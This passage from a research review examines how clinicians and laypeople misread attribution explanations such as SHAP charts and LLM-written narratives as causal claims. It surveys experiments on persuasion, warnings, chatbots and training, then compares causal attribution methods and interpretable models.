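A developer could try to meet the requirement by telling a causal story about the prediction without making causal claims about the world. Cedro and Martens' own example comes close to this. It concerns a 22-year-old credit applicant whose age counted in their favour, and the narrative never claims that young people are better at repaying loans. But it describes the model as starting with the loan amount, then turning to age, then building on that with the fact that the applicant rents. This sequence makes the narrative easier to follow, but it isn't in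 the Shapley values, which average over every order of the features.

Cedro and Martens also propose seven automatic measures of how narrative a text is. One measures how much less predictable the text becomes when its sentences are shuffled. Another gives higher scores to text with cause-and-effect structure. These measures assess the form of the text, not whether a stated cause is real. A developer who used them to choose prompts could therefore get explanations that make more causal claims but are no more accurate.

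### What the language model adds

In *Who Are You Explaining To?*, Musicco, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) warn that language models asked to put attribution scores into words tend to confuse attribution with causation. Their system, which explains predictions of diabetes and stroke, has a separate language-model reviewer check each draft. One of the reviewer's five checks is that the text describes the predictive model's behaviour and makes no claim about diagnosis or causation.

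In one stroke case, the reviewer rejected a draft for a patient that listed hypertension and gender among the reasons for a positive prediction, although both had lowered the score. Musicco and colleagues found that the finished texts for patients and clinicians were preferred to those from 11 alternative methods, but a preference can't show whether readers formed correct beliefs about what causes a stroke.

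Van den Bulck and colleagues looked for errors on a larger scale. Five language models wrote explanations for 400 people with unfavourable predictions, 100 from each of four data sets on credit, employment and education. The explanations contained plausible but false statements, and particular feature values tended to trigger them.

The researchers also varied whether the prompt revealed protected attributes such as sex or race, always with a note that the prediction model had not used them. Revealing them still changed the text. People from groups that have faced discrimination, or that stereotypes associate with worse outcomes, got less explanation or a more negative tone. The prediction and the scores had not changed, so the difference must have come from the language model. A more faithful language model removed the group differences in false statements, which suggests this problem may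 shrink as models improve, but the differences in tone and coverage remained.

Other developers add outside knowledge on purpose. Chandrasekaran, Zikos and colleagues (2026), in *NEURON*, built a system that predicts which intensive-care patients with acute heart failure will die in hospital. Its language model receives the SHAP scores, the patient's clinical notes, a medical terminology and a hand-made collection of clinical knowledge. The resulting explanations scored 0.807 on measures meant to reflect human judgement, while the SHAP output scored 0.558.

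A doctor may well find such a text a more useful summary of the patient than a chart, but it is probably worse evidence about the model it explains. The medical knowledge in the text comes from the notes and the reference material, so the text can agree with medicine even where the model does not. In the pneumonia case, a language model with clinical knowledge might explain the low score for asthma by adding that asthmatic patients receive closer monitoring, which would be true but would make a dangerous pattern look sensible.

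### Text about another model's scores

In some experiments, the text describes how another model reached its prediction. A doctor can't check this description by examining the patient. In others, a language model makes the diagnosis itself and writes its own justification, which consists mainly of medical claims that a doctor can check against the scan. Causal language is also more appropriate in these justifications, because why a patient is ill is a causal question. But even a medically correct justification may not explain why the language model chose that diagnosis.

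The experiments below are evidence about persuasion. None of them measured whether people mistook a correlation for a cause of the outcome, and people can be persuaded without making that mistake.

*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) reports a trial with 63 surgeons and physicians who had prescribed blood products before operations. They made decisions about written cases before and after seeing advice from a decision-support system. The trial compared three displays, with six cases for each: the result alone, the result with SHAP scores, and the result with SHAP scores and a clinical explanation. Clinicians accepted the advice more readily with the clinical explanation than with either other display. Trust, satisfaction and usability all correlated with acceptance.

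Acceptance in a trial like this means how far people move towards the advice. A surgeon who plans to order two units of blood, sees a recommendation of four and settles on three has moved halfway. This helps the patient only if four was a better answer than two. The result may mean that clinicians find advice more convincing when it comes with a mechanism, or only that they found the SHAP chart hard to read and were glad of an interpretation. To tell which, researchers would need a fourth display that described the scores in plain words without any medical mechanism.

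*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested whether well-written narratives help readers make decisions, but used language models in place of human readers. A model forecast a French household's weekly electricity use, and GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 wrote narratives from the SHAP scores for 60 weekly forecasts. The same two language models then made 2,730 judgements across five experiments, with and without narratives.

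In the first experiment, participants judged whether the forecast's error was small, medium, large or very large. They were right 41.7% of the time when they had the SHAP scores and the forecasting model's accuracy figures, and 39.2% when they also had the narrative, a difference that could easily be chance. The test was weak because the error was medium in 29 of the 60 weeks, so answering "medium" every time would have been right 48% of the time.

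The other four experiments also found no gain in accuracy. In one, the judges had to say how the forecast would respond if a feature changed, which is a question about the causes of the prediction. Another used abnormal inputs that should have made the judges suspicious, but the narratives seemed to make them less likely to flag the forecast as unreliable. Lukassen and colleagues also found that adding text raised the judges' confidence whatever the text contained. People may react differently, so these results are best treated as predictions to test on human readers.

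### A language model's reasons for its own answer

Marusich and colleagues tested 320 laypeople on explanations that GPT-4o wrote for its own predictions. Half judged whether a person earned more than a certain income, and half judged whether a student would pass a course. In each half, one group saw only the prediction, and the other three also saw an explanation that was neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive. For the persuasive version, the researchers prompted GPT-4o to give its decision first and then argue for it. Each participant judged 20 cases and learned after every answer whether it was right.

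More persuasive text made no clear difference to accuracy (p = 0.44), although the researchers had expected it to lower accuracy. The type of explanation affected how often people followed the AI (p = 0.03), but accounted for only about 3% of the variation. People relied on the AI more when they saw narratives, whether it was right or wrong, so the extra correct answers and extra mistakes roughly cancelled out. Exploratory analyses suggested that the more persuasive texts may have made people slower and worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones.

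The results for radiologists look better. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 US radiologists each typed in a diagnosis for 20 cases, based on a short description and at least one CT or MRI image per case. A control group of 24 worked without AI. The others saw one of three kinds of output from GPT-4: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of the five most likely diagnoses with short justifications, or step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis.

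| GPT-4 output | GPT-4's own accuracy | Gain over no AI, in points (95% interval) | Followed right diagnoses | Followed wrong diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | +5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% (first on the list) | +2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 91–94% | 30% |

The ranges in the last two columns cover cases with correct and incorrect explanations. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were also 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only a diagnosis (p = 0.04).

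Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists spot GPT-4's errors. The table supports this when the reasoning is compared with the list of five, which seems to have led radiologists to many wrong diagnoses. But the group that saw only a diagnosis rejected wrong answers about as often as the group that saw the reasoning.

It is also unclear whether the radiologists were checking the reasoning. When GPT-4's diagnosis was right, they followed it 91% of the time if the reasoning was also right and 94% if the reasoning contained errors. They may have judged the diagnosis against the image and paid less attention to the argument for it.

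Part of the gain also came from better advice. GPT-4 was right in 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step and in 15 when it gave only a diagnosis. When Spitzer and colleagues adjusted statistically for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct, the step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage (p = 0.016). It had no significant advantage when they kept only the cases in which all three outputs were equally right or equally wrong, but they point out that this check drops the cases where the AI's help made the most difference.

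So the reasoning probably helped, but the experiment doesn't show that it helped by exposing mistakes. Only four diagnoses in the step-by-step format were wrong, which is too few to test that well. GPT-4 and GPT-4o are also old models, and a newer one would make fewer mistakes on such cases, though perhaps more convincing ones.

### Skin disease, with and without training

In August 2026, *Nature Medicine* published a study of skin diagnosis led by Orson Xu of Columbia University. Its nearly 800 participants ranged from laypeople to primary care physicians, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a summary from Xu's department, Columbia DBMI. Zewe's MIT News article, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, lists the kinds of help the study compared: a prediction with a confidence level, similar images, a heatmap, and a plain-language explanation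 from a language model. Laypeople decided whether a mole was cancerous, while physicians had the harder task of listing the skin diseases an image might show.

The language model's explanations had the largest effect on laypeople's accuracy, whether the AI was right or wrong. *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026), a report from the digital-health news site DHInsights, says that the AI's diagnosis and explanation together raised accuracy by 13.4% when the AI was right and lowered it by 21.1% when the AI was wrong. A wrong diagnosis without an explanation lowered accuracy by 14.6%.

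If these figures are percentage points, an AI with text improves laypeople's accuracy overall only when it is right more than about 61% of the time, because

13.4 × 0.61 ≈ 21.1 × 0.39

Most diagnostic models would pass that test, and laypeople in the study became more accurate overall. But they also became more confident in their wrong answers. Zewe adds that they found vague or generic explanations more convincing, which suggests they weren't learning how to examine a mole.

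Physicians were much harder to mislead. Their accuracy held up when the AI gave bad advice with a convincing rationale. DHInsights reports that their accuracy rose by 25.8% with the AI's prediction alone and by 17.7% with the language model's explanation. Zewe describes clinicians as performing best with the prediction alone, but the difference was not statistically significant. One benefit of the explanation was that physicians' confidence better matched whether they were right.

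The two groups had different tasks, so expertise may not explain the whole gap between them. A comparison between medical students and experienced doctors is more informative because both did the same diagnostic task. According to Columbia DBMI, the students deferred to wrong advice noticeably more than the doctors did. Xu attributes this to experts being able to check the text against what they already know, while beginners treat it as part of the evidence.

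These findings are about persuasion. According to DHInsights, the explanations often relied on skin features that were ambiguous or hard to see. A layperson who accepts that a mole has an irregular border, and is therefore probably cancerous, makes a mistake if they trust the observation because the text sounds confident. This is not a mistake about causes, since the border is only a sign of the disease.

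Xu's account of why doctors did well also suggests that they may do less well when they can't check an explanation themselves. A doctor can compare a claim about a mole with the image, but has no similar way to check a claim about how a prediction model used blood pressure.

Columbia DBMI reports that even physicians deferred more to the AI when they saw its suggestion before forming their own judgement, and that the language model's explanations produced particularly strong deference when they came first. An alert like COMPOSER's appears when the nurse opens the patient's chart, so any written explanation would often come before the nurse had formed a judgement.

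## Do warnings, training or better interfaces correct the misreading?

Two kinds of correction have worked on laypeople. In one experiment, a repeated note stopped explanations from making people more willing to act on a correlation. In another, a chatbot told people what a chart couldn't show and then gave them one that could. They became more than twice as likely to notice when a chart didn't answer a question. No published study seems to have tested either correction on clinicians or lawyers. The trials of doctors trained in AI were about chatbots' diagnoses, and these doctors still did worse when the advice was wrong.

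### A note about correlation

Tešić and Hahn's second experiment, with 271 laypeople, used the same question about Tom's salary and the same nine factors as the first. Participants again heard nothing about AI, saw only a prediction, or saw a prediction with counterfactual explanations. This time, half of each group also read an "important note", which made six groups of 44 to 46 people. The note appeared on its own page, and participants saw a reminder of it before they answered the questions. Its wording depended on the group:

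- People who heard nothing about AI read that correlation does not imply causation, so a factor that goes with a higher salary may not cause one.
- People who saw only the prediction read that AI systems learn correlations, so the factors the system uses may not cause a higher salary.
- People who saw explanations read the same, plus a sentence saying that the explanations also describe correlations, not what actually causes a higher salary.

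The note made people who saw explanations less willing to recommend action. It did not significantly change any other answer in any group. The table compares people who saw both the explanations and the note with the other five groups.

| Comparison group | Willingness to recommend action, with explanations and the note |
|---|---|
| Explanations, no note | Lower (p = 0.01) |
| Prediction only, no note | No clear difference (p = 0.63) |
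| Prediction only, with note | No clear difference (p = 0.63) |
| Nothing about AI, no note | Higher (p < 0.001) |
| Nothing about AI, with note | Higher (p = 0.002) |

The note therefore cancelled the extra effect of the explanations, but participants given the note were still more willing to recommend action than people who had heard nothing about AI. The last two rows come from the appendix of Tešić and Hahn's preprint. For the difference between seeing only a prediction and hearing nothing about AI, the appendix gives p < 0.001, but the main text gives 0.02, which seems to belong to the comparison between explanations and predictions alone. If so, the evidence that a prediction alone has an effect is stronger than the main text reports, and the note did not clearly reduce that effect (p = 0.39).

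Among people who saw explanations, belief that the factors predict salary was about the same with the note as without it (p = 0.59), so the note did not make people dismiss the AI system altogether. Those who saw the note seem to have understood the difference between predicting a salary and raising one.

But the note seems to have lowered recommendations for almost all the factors, including some that plausibly do raise pay. A general warning doesn't identify which correlations are causal. A doctor who applied it to every bar on a chart might ignore a treatable problem, such as anaemia, that the chart had usefully highlighted.

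The session took less than nine minutes on average, so the experiment doesn't show whether the effect lasts. Because the reminder came just before the question, participants may also have guessed which answer the researchers wanted. Where the experiment found no clear difference, it could have missed a modest one, since each group had only about 45 people.

Research on news reports supports the basic result. Tešić and Hahn took the idea for their note partly from *Correcting statistical misinformation about scientific findings in the media* (Irving, Clark and colleagues, 2022), an experiment with 129 laypeople on news that presents a correlation as a cause. Irving and colleagues found strong evidence for their main prediction, that readers would make fewer causal inferences and more correlational ones after a correction. *Debunking decreases mistaken causal inferences*, a direct replication,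 found the same, with effect sizes of 0.65 and 0.72. Irving and colleagues also point out that retracted information tends to stay in memory and influence later reasoning, so one warning at the start of a job may not be enough.

### Why a similar warning may have failed in the bail experiment

The law students in the bail experiment also heard that the explanations were correlational, yet most of those who saw rules that didn't mention race or gender approved the model. The two experiments differ in at least three ways that could explain this, but these are hypotheses because no study has compared them.

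Unlike the salary participants, the law students had firm ideas about which features a good model should leave out. A list of features that met this standard may have mattered more to them than a general warning. But law students also learn to weigh evidence, so one could just as reasonably have expected them to take the warning more seriously.

Repetition may also matter. Participants in the salary study saw reminders just before they answered, while the law students apparently heard the warning once, before they saw the rules.

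The most convincing difference between the warnings is in what they addressed. Tešić and Hahn's note said that a factor might not cause a higher salary, which nearly answered the question participants then faced of whether Tom should act on that factor to raise his salary. The law students' warning did not address their mistaken belief that the model ignored race.

An experiment could separate these possibilities by varying the subject of the warning and how often people see it. Some participants would read that the listed features may not cause crime, and others that the model may use race even if race isn't listed. The experiment would also need a group that sees no warning. If the subject matters more than repetition, a single warning about race should lower approval more than several reminders about the causes of crime. Including both laypeople and law students would test the effect of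 expertise.

### More explanations don't correct the first one

The nine interviews by Xuan and colleagues suggest that giving people more information instead of warnings often fails to correct the misreading. In the second stage, participants who had misread the explanations of Alex's score when they saw them one at a time were shown the SHAP chart, the counterfactual explanation and the ICE curves together on one dashboard. Together, the three explanations contained the answers to all four of the interviewer's questions, and participants had to say which one they were using for each answer.

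Many participants kept using whichever explanation they had found most intuitive. One had wrongly ranked the features by their ICE curves, then saw that the SHAP chart seemed to match and took this as proof that the curves show importance. Another decided that Alex's number of loans had helped the score because it was at the peak of its curve and was missing from the counterfactual's list of changes, though neither fact shows that it helped. A third found the SHAP chart confusing and ignored it, although it was the only one of the three explanations that could be used to answer the question.

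In the third stage, participants chose one explanation and asked a chatbot about it. The chatbot picked a suitable explanation for each question and ran the software to produce it, but never said why the original explanation was unsuitable. Participants often still misunderstood the explanations. One read about the SHAP scores and still thought the features in a counterfactual must be the important ones. Another wanted to keep using the ICE curves to judge importance because the curves also showed what would happen if a value changed.

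Both tools gave people the right answer without showing them that they had reached their old answer the wrong way. Xuan and colleagues don't report how many of the nine interviewees corrected each mistake, so the interviews can't show how often extra explanations help.

### Stating what a chart cannot show

Xuan and colleagues then built a chatbot that does point out the mistake. It has a written entry for each type of explanation, covering what the explanation is for, how the software produces it and what readers can't conclude from it. A language model, GPT-5.1, works out what the user wants to know and compares that with the entry for the chart on screen.

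Suppose someone looking at ICE curves asks which feature mattered most. The chatbot replies that each curve shows how the score would change if one feature varied and the others stayed fixed, not how much that feature contributed to the current score. It then produces a SHAP chart, which addresses the question, and leaves the curves on the screen for comparison.

The online study tested this on 316 people, most of whom knew little about AI. Half worked with SHAP charts and half with ICE curves. In each half, one group saw the chart with a brief description of what it shows. A second group could also question a chatbot that stated the chart's limits, and a third had the full version of the chatbot, which also supplied a suitable explanation. Both chatbot groups had to ask at least five questions about each of two practice applicants.

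Everyone then took a test on two new applicants, without the chatbot. Of the ten questions, four were within the chart's scope. The other six were not, and the right answer to them was "cannot tell from this explanation". These are the results for SHAP charts:

| What people had in the practice phase | All questions | Questions the chart could answer | Questions it could not answer |
|---|---|---|---|
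| Chart and brief description | 49.3% | 67.6% | 28.7% |
| Plus a chatbot that states limits | 61.5% | 79.2% | 49.7% |
| Plus a chatbot that states limits and supplies a suitable explanation | 76.0% | 80.4% | 65.7% |

For ICE curves, accuracy on questions outside their scope rose from 16.4% to 34.3% and then to 60.6%. Overall accuracy rose from 40.1% to 49.2% and then to 72.0%.

The published SHAP figures are slightly inconsistent. Combining the separate results for the four answerable and six unanswerable questions gives overall scores of 44.3%, 61.5% and 71.6%, which differ from the published overall scores. In both sets of figures, the groups are in the same order and the gain from the full chatbot is about 27 points.

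The overall score is also hard to interpret, because someone who answered "cannot tell" every time would get 60%, so the separate results are more useful. Without a chatbot, people did about as well on the unanswerable SHAP questions as they would have by guessing randomly among the listed options, which would give roughly 28%. With the chatbots, accuracy also rose on the questions that the chart could answer, so the chatbots didn't simply teach people to say "cannot tell" more often.

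#### The link to research on misconceptions

Xuan and colleagues based their design on research into how people give up false beliefs. According to that research, correct information alone often leaves a misconception in place, because people don't notice that the two conflict. A refutation text works better. It names the false belief, explains why it is wrong and offers a correct alternative.

Only the full version supplied both the refutation and the alternative. The dashboard and the first chatbot supplied just the alternative. The version that stated limits supplied just the refutation, and its users still missed half of the unanswerable questions about SHAP charts and almost two-thirds of those about ICE curves. Tešić and Hahn's note also lacked an alternative. In it, they told people that a factor might not raise Tom's salary, but not what would.

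People also seem to dislike hearing only about limits. Those who used the limits-only chatbot with a SHAP chart rated the chart as less detailed than people without a chatbot did. The rating was higher again among people who used the full version of the chatbot.

#### What the online study leaves open

The chatbot groups spent about six minutes longer on the study than the group without a chatbot. They also read that their goal was to find out what the explanation could and could not provide, and saw suggested questions about its limits, which is close to coaching for the test. The extra time and coaching can't easily explain the gap between the two chatbots, though, because their users had the same instructions and spent similar amounts of time with them.

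The study also had no group that received a suitable explanation without a statement of limits. Xuan and colleagues left this group out because the interviews had already suggested that a suitable explanation alone doesn't work, so the claim that people need to hear about the limits still depends largely on nine interviews.

A more practical problem is that the chatbot responds only when asked a question. In Xuan and colleagues' earlier study, people who misinterpreted explanations were overconfident about their answers, and a nurse who feels sure of what a chart means has no reason to ask. The online participants, by contrast, had to ask questions. The chatbot can also select the wrong tool. In a manual check of 100 questions from users of the full version, it selected the right one 83 times.

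All ten test questions were about the model, such as whether its score would rise if a value increased. None covered what would improve the applicant's actual finances, or whether a bank should use the model. The study shows that people can learn what a chart reveals about a prediction. Tešić and Hahn's experiment is still the main evidence that a warning can weaken a false belief about what causes the outcome.

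### Training clinicians

No published trial seems to have trained clinicians to interpret attribution scores and then tested whether they made fewer causal errors. The closest evidence comes from doctors who used chatbots.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They worked through six written cases and could consult diagnostic advice from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors into the advice for three of the cases.

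Diagnostic reasoning scores averaged 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with the flawed advice, an adjusted difference of 14.0 points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. The flawed-advice group also got sound advice on three of the six cases, so the average difference probably understates the harm from each wrong answer that a doctor read.

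This shows that doctors could still be misled by bad advice after taking the course. Both groups had taken it, so comparing them can't show whether it helped.

A follow-up trial by Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, had more success by changing the display. In it, 72 doctors trained in AI worked through six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained errors in three. Half of the doctors also saw the chatbot's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating from three language models of different families, shown with a traffic light. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

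The traffic light showed doctors when to be suspicious, which a general course can't do. But the trial tested it together with the benchmark figure, so either could have produced the gain. The method also depends on the other models not making the same error, which may be more likely when the error is planted than when it comes from the training data. For example, several models trained on the same pneumonia records would probably all have learned that asthma looks protective.

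Training can reduce causal errors outside medicine. *Causal theory error in college students' understanding of science studies* tested an intervention for students who inferred causes from correlational studies, and reports a substantial improvement. The paper argues that judging a causal claim requires considering other causal theories that fit the same evidence. A similar exercise for clinicians could show a bar for low blood pressure and ask for three reasons why the model might use it. Sepsis may have lowered the pressure, low readings may have prompted doctors to look for sepsis, or another illness may have caused both. It is unknown whether such practice would carry over to a busy shift.

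Other advice has less evidence to support it. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a review, recommends that clinicians assess the patient before seeing the AI's advice and practise with deliberately wrong recommendations. Both ideas are sensible, but the review doesn't test them.

Any test of training needs to measure whether people understand an explanation, not how much they use or like it. *Explainable AI for Equitable Nurse Scheduling* reports that after a one-hour course, 82 of 156 nurses regularly looked at SHAP explanations of their rosters. It presents the course as an effective way to encourage use, but acknowledges that nobody checked whether the nurses interpreted the rankings correctly. In Ud Din and colleagues' review of medical imaging, 25 of 33 studies reported that explanations were good for understanding, often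 based on clinicians' own ratings. One study in the review found that what clinicians understood often differed from what they thought they understood.

### Wording and labels

Clearer labels can help people read a chart, but they may not correct what people infer from it. Some of the heart specialists Haas and colleagues interviewed didn't understand the axis of the SHAP chart at first, and one said they didn't know what a SHAP value was. A brief explanation cleared this up, and most then called the chart intuitive. Clinicians in the study still talked about using the SHAP explanations to choose treatment.

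The best evidence on wording comes from science news. *Numerate people are less likely to be biased by regular science reporting* cites research by Seifert and others in which 63% of participants accepted a causal claim on correlational evidence alone. It also cites studies suggesting that caveats and better chart design may reduce the problem. Attribution charts need their own tests because readers must distinguish statements about the model from statements about the patient, while a news story about coffee and heart disease involves no statements about a model.

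Adding a reason to a correlation can make the misreading worse. *Explanation of observational data engenders a causal belief about smoking and cancer* reports that readers draw causal conclusions when researchers suggest why a correlation exists. A display that says "low blood pressure, which reduces oxygen to the organs" may therefore encourage the causal reading that a warning underneath is meant to prevent.

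*Cardiotoxicity of Anthracyclines and HER2‐Targeted Therapies*, a review for heart and cancer specialists, offers a good alternative. It tells readers that a high SHAP value means the model relies heavily on a feature, but that the feature may not cause the outcome. The statement is accurate and short enough to show on a screen, but the review doesn't test it on readers. No published experiment seems to have compared "increased the predicted risk" with "increased the risk" on the same attribution chart, although such an experiment would cost little.

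### A checklist for researchers

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use attribution scores. It asks for three kinds of information:

- **The question:** the model and the output it explains, what counts as a feature and how the display changes the scores, and the baseline for comparison.
- **The method:** what replaces an absent feature, how the software samples combinations of features, which mathematical properties the scores have, and how large the approximation error is.
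- **The evidence:** a check that the scores change when random weights replace the learned ones or random labels the real ones, measures of faithfulness and stability, and any known weaknesses that apply.

The items on the method would clear up some confusion. In the invented drug example, the same treatment looked helpful in one version of SHAP and harmful in the other. A reader who knew which version each chart used could tell why they differed.

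The checklist is less likely to prevent a causal misreading. Sarpong and Commey list this mistake in their table of known weaknesses, so the tenth item should lead authors to mention it, but neither of their two sample reports does. The credit model report warns about the correlation between income and the ratio of debt to income, and the image classifier report warns about technical problems with the method. An author could follow either sample closely and still write that a feature "increased the risk".

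Sarpong and Commey describe the checklist as a proposal, not an agreed standard. They don't report testing its effect on authors or readers, so it may not help anyone understand the scores better. Researchers could test this by asking reviewers to assess papers with and without the ten items and counting the unsupported causal claims they let through. Even if the checklist worked, it would help a nurse only if someone put the information on the screen the nurse uses.

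### A text for a clinical display

The text below adapts these findings to the invented sepsis chart. The last figure is also invented, and a hospital would replace it with one from its own records.

> **Predicted risk of sepsis: 45%** (department average: 10%)
>
> Recorded values that moved the score: low blood pressure +20, high lactate +10, antibiotic order +8, age −3.
>
> These numbers describe the model's calculation. They do not show what is making this patient ill or what treatment would help.
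>
> They also do not show how the score would respond to a different value. "Recalculate" shows that, but a lower score would not mean that changing the value helps the patient.
>
> The model may use information not listed here.
>
> At this threshold, about 1 alert in 5 is correct.

Nobody has tested the text as a whole, and the evidence for its parts varies:

| Part of the text | Evidence | What is missing |
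|---|---|---|
| "Moved the score" instead of "raised the risk" | What SHAP measures | Any test of the wording |
| Not what is making the patient ill | Tešić and Hahn's note, on laypeople | A test on clinicians, with SHAP charts |
| What the numbers can't show, with a way to find out | Xuan and colleagues' online study, on laypeople | A test without a chatbot |
| Unlisted information | The mistake in the bail experiment | Any test of the warning |
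| Accuracy of alerts | Qazi and colleagues' trial, on doctors | A test without the traffic light |

The "Recalculate" button carries its own risk because its result is in effect a counterfactual explanation, and such explanations made Tešić and Hahn's participants more willing to recommend action. The warning about treatment therefore appears again beside the button.

Six short paragraphs may also be too much for an alert. Xuan and colleagues advise against listing every limitation at once and designed their chatbot to mention only the one relevant to the user's question. A hospital could always show the score, the alert accuracy and the warning about treatment, and show the rest when someone opens the list of values.

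## Would causal explanations, simpler models or direct testing serve the deployment decision better?

Direct testing is the best basis for a deployment decision, because it measures how a model performs on new patients and what happens once staff use it. Causal explanations are more useful for choosing treatments, and models simple enough to read make some faults easier to spot. But tests can miss failures that nobody thought to look for, so explanations can still help people decide what to test.

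### Explanations that compute causal effects

If people read attribution scores as causal, one solution is to give them scores that are. *Causal Shapley Values* keeps the Shapley formula but changes what fills in for the unknown features:

v(S) = E[ f(X) | do(X_S = x_S) ]

Janzing and colleagues applied "do" to the numbers entered into the program, where changing one number does not change the others. Here it applies to the real features, so changing one also changes whatever it affects. For example, setting the season to winter makes a low temperature more likely.

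The paper illustrates this with a model that predicts bike rentals in Washington, D.C. On both 10 October and 3 December 2012, the temperature was about 13°C and the model predicted just over 6,000 rentals. Marginal scores explained the two predictions almost identically, mainly by temperature. Causal scores also credited the season, so the explanations differed between a day that was cool for October and one that was warm for December.

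The user has to supply a partial causal order, such as "season comes before weather". For related features with no clear order, the user also has to say whether they share a common cause or influence each other. The invented drug example, in which doctors gave a helpful drug mostly to severely ill patients, shows how much depends on this. For a severe patient who got the drug, the expected outputs are:

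| Known features | Severity affects who gets the drug (correct) | The drug affects severity (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 25.8% | 25.8% |
| drug | 24% | 33.6% |
| severe | 42% | 45% |
| both | 40% | 40% |

With the correct order, the drug's score is ½(24 − 25.8) + ½(40 − 42) = −1.9 points. With the arrow reversed, it is ½(33.6 − 25.8) + ½(40 − 45) = +1.4 points, and the drug looks harmful. More records of the same kind would not expose the mistake, because both graphs fit them equally well. A doctor would be unlikely to make this mistake about severity, but the causal direction is less obvious for many pairs of clinical measurements.

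One variant of the method counts only the orders in which causes come before their effects, which makes its scores sensitive to the order declared. In one of the paper's examples, two features each score ¼. Declaring that the first comes before the second changes the scores to 0 and ½, even though neither feature affects the other.

Even with the right causal graph, causal Shapley values measure effects on the model's prediction, not on the real outcome. If someone pushes a barometer's needle to "high", a weather model that uses the reading will predict fairer weather, so the reading gets a nonzero causal Shapley value even though the weather stays the same. An antibiotic order would also get one in a sepsis model, because it changes the prediction without causing sepsis.

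#### Learning effects from artificial data

FADO, the method from Flaxman and colleagues, needs no graph from the user and does not explain a prediction model. It takes a table of past cases and estimates how the outcome would change if someone moved each feature from a low value to a high one:

Δᵢ = E[ Y | do(Xᵢ = +1) ] − E[ Y | do(Xᵢ = −1) ]

Here −1 and +1 are one standard deviation below and above the feature's average. Flaxman and colleagues trained a neural network on artificial data sets with known causes, so that it learned to estimate the effects from the table alone.

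FADO's causal assumptions therefore come from the artificial data it was trained on. When several causal graphs fit a hospital's records equally well, FADO roughly averages over them, weighting each by how common it was in training. Its estimates correlated at up to 0.98 with the true effects in new artificial data. The correlation fell to 0.83 when there were hidden common causes, and to 0.79 when all relationships were linear with bell-curve noise, which can make the direction of a cause impossible to determine. SHAP scores, which aren't meant to measure effects on the outcome, had correlations of 0.34 to 0.64.

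FADO also failed to detect when the outcome had leaked into the input data. Flaxman and colleagues added a column to data from a marketing experiment, made from the outcome itself plus some noise. Changing that column could not change the outcome, but FADO estimated that it had a large effect, about one standard deviation. A hospital could not rely on FADO to catch this kind of leak before deploying a model.

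#### Dividing the effect of treatments

Georgiades and Varnava (2026), in *CAS*, start from actions instead of features. Their Causal Attribution Score divides the combined effect of several actions on the outcome, using the Shapley formula. Suppose a patient's risk of death is 40% without treatment, 36% with fluids, 28% with antibiotics and 20% with both (invented numbers). Then

fluids: ½(36 − 40) + ½(20 − 28) = −6 points

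antibiotics: ½(28 − 40) + ½(20 − 36) = −14 points

The score converts these effects into shares of the total, 30% for fluids and 70% for antibiotics. The shares don't show whether a treatment raises or lowers the risk, so they would be the same if fluids raised it by 6 points. Georgiades and Varnava therefore also provide a signed version of the score, and advise also considering the original effects when choosing an action.

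To estimate the four risks from records, researchers must assume that they have measured every common cause of treatment and outcome, and that similar patients received each combination of treatments. They must also specify whether one patient's treatment can affect another's outcome. If an unrecorded common cause distorted the estimates, as severity did in the drug example, the percentages in the score would still look precise.

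In simulations with known answers, estimating each action separately gave an average error in the shares of 0.173, and accounting for combinations of actions cut it to 0.107. This advantage disappeared when the actions didn't interact, as it should. Georgiades and Varnava also analysed real data from an experiment that offered unemployed people a bonus for finding work, and those results were less stable. For one typical person, the estimated effect was about 7% less time out of work in the main analysis, but about 14% less on average over five reruns with different random splits. A related score divides this estimated effect among the person's characteristics, so it can't be more reliable than the estimate itself.

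#### Does causal knowledge help with deployment?

All three methods can be criticized for depending on causal knowledge, which is often what people hope to get from an explanation. Zapata Gonzalez (2026), in *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models for Decision Support*, accepts that nobody can confirm in practice that a causal graph is exactly right. The paper's reply is that people make causal assumptions anyway, and a graph lets others see and challenge them.

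That is a good reason to use causal methods when choosing a treatment, but a weaker one when deciding whether to deploy a model, because even a perfect account of what causes sepsis doesn't show how well a model predicts it. Flaxman and colleagues suggest looking into features that predict the outcome but don't seem to cause it. In a sepsis model, these would include both the antibiotic order, which the model shouldn't rely on, and low blood pressure, which is a legitimate warning sign, so someone would still have to tell them apart.

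### Models simple enough to read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should stop explaining black-box models for high-stakes decisions and use readable models instead. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) recounts one of her examples, in which an explanation method gave almost the same explanation for why a picture of a dog showed a husky as for why it showed a flute. A readable model avoids this problem because it doesn't need a separate explanation.

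Zapata Gonzalez says that readable models, usually criticized as less accurate, can compete with complex ones on data in tables, although images and text are harder. Abgrall, Holder and colleagues (2024), in *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?*, likewise say that the difference in accuracy is often minimal for structured medical data. A hospital may have no readable model that is accurate enough for chest X-rays.

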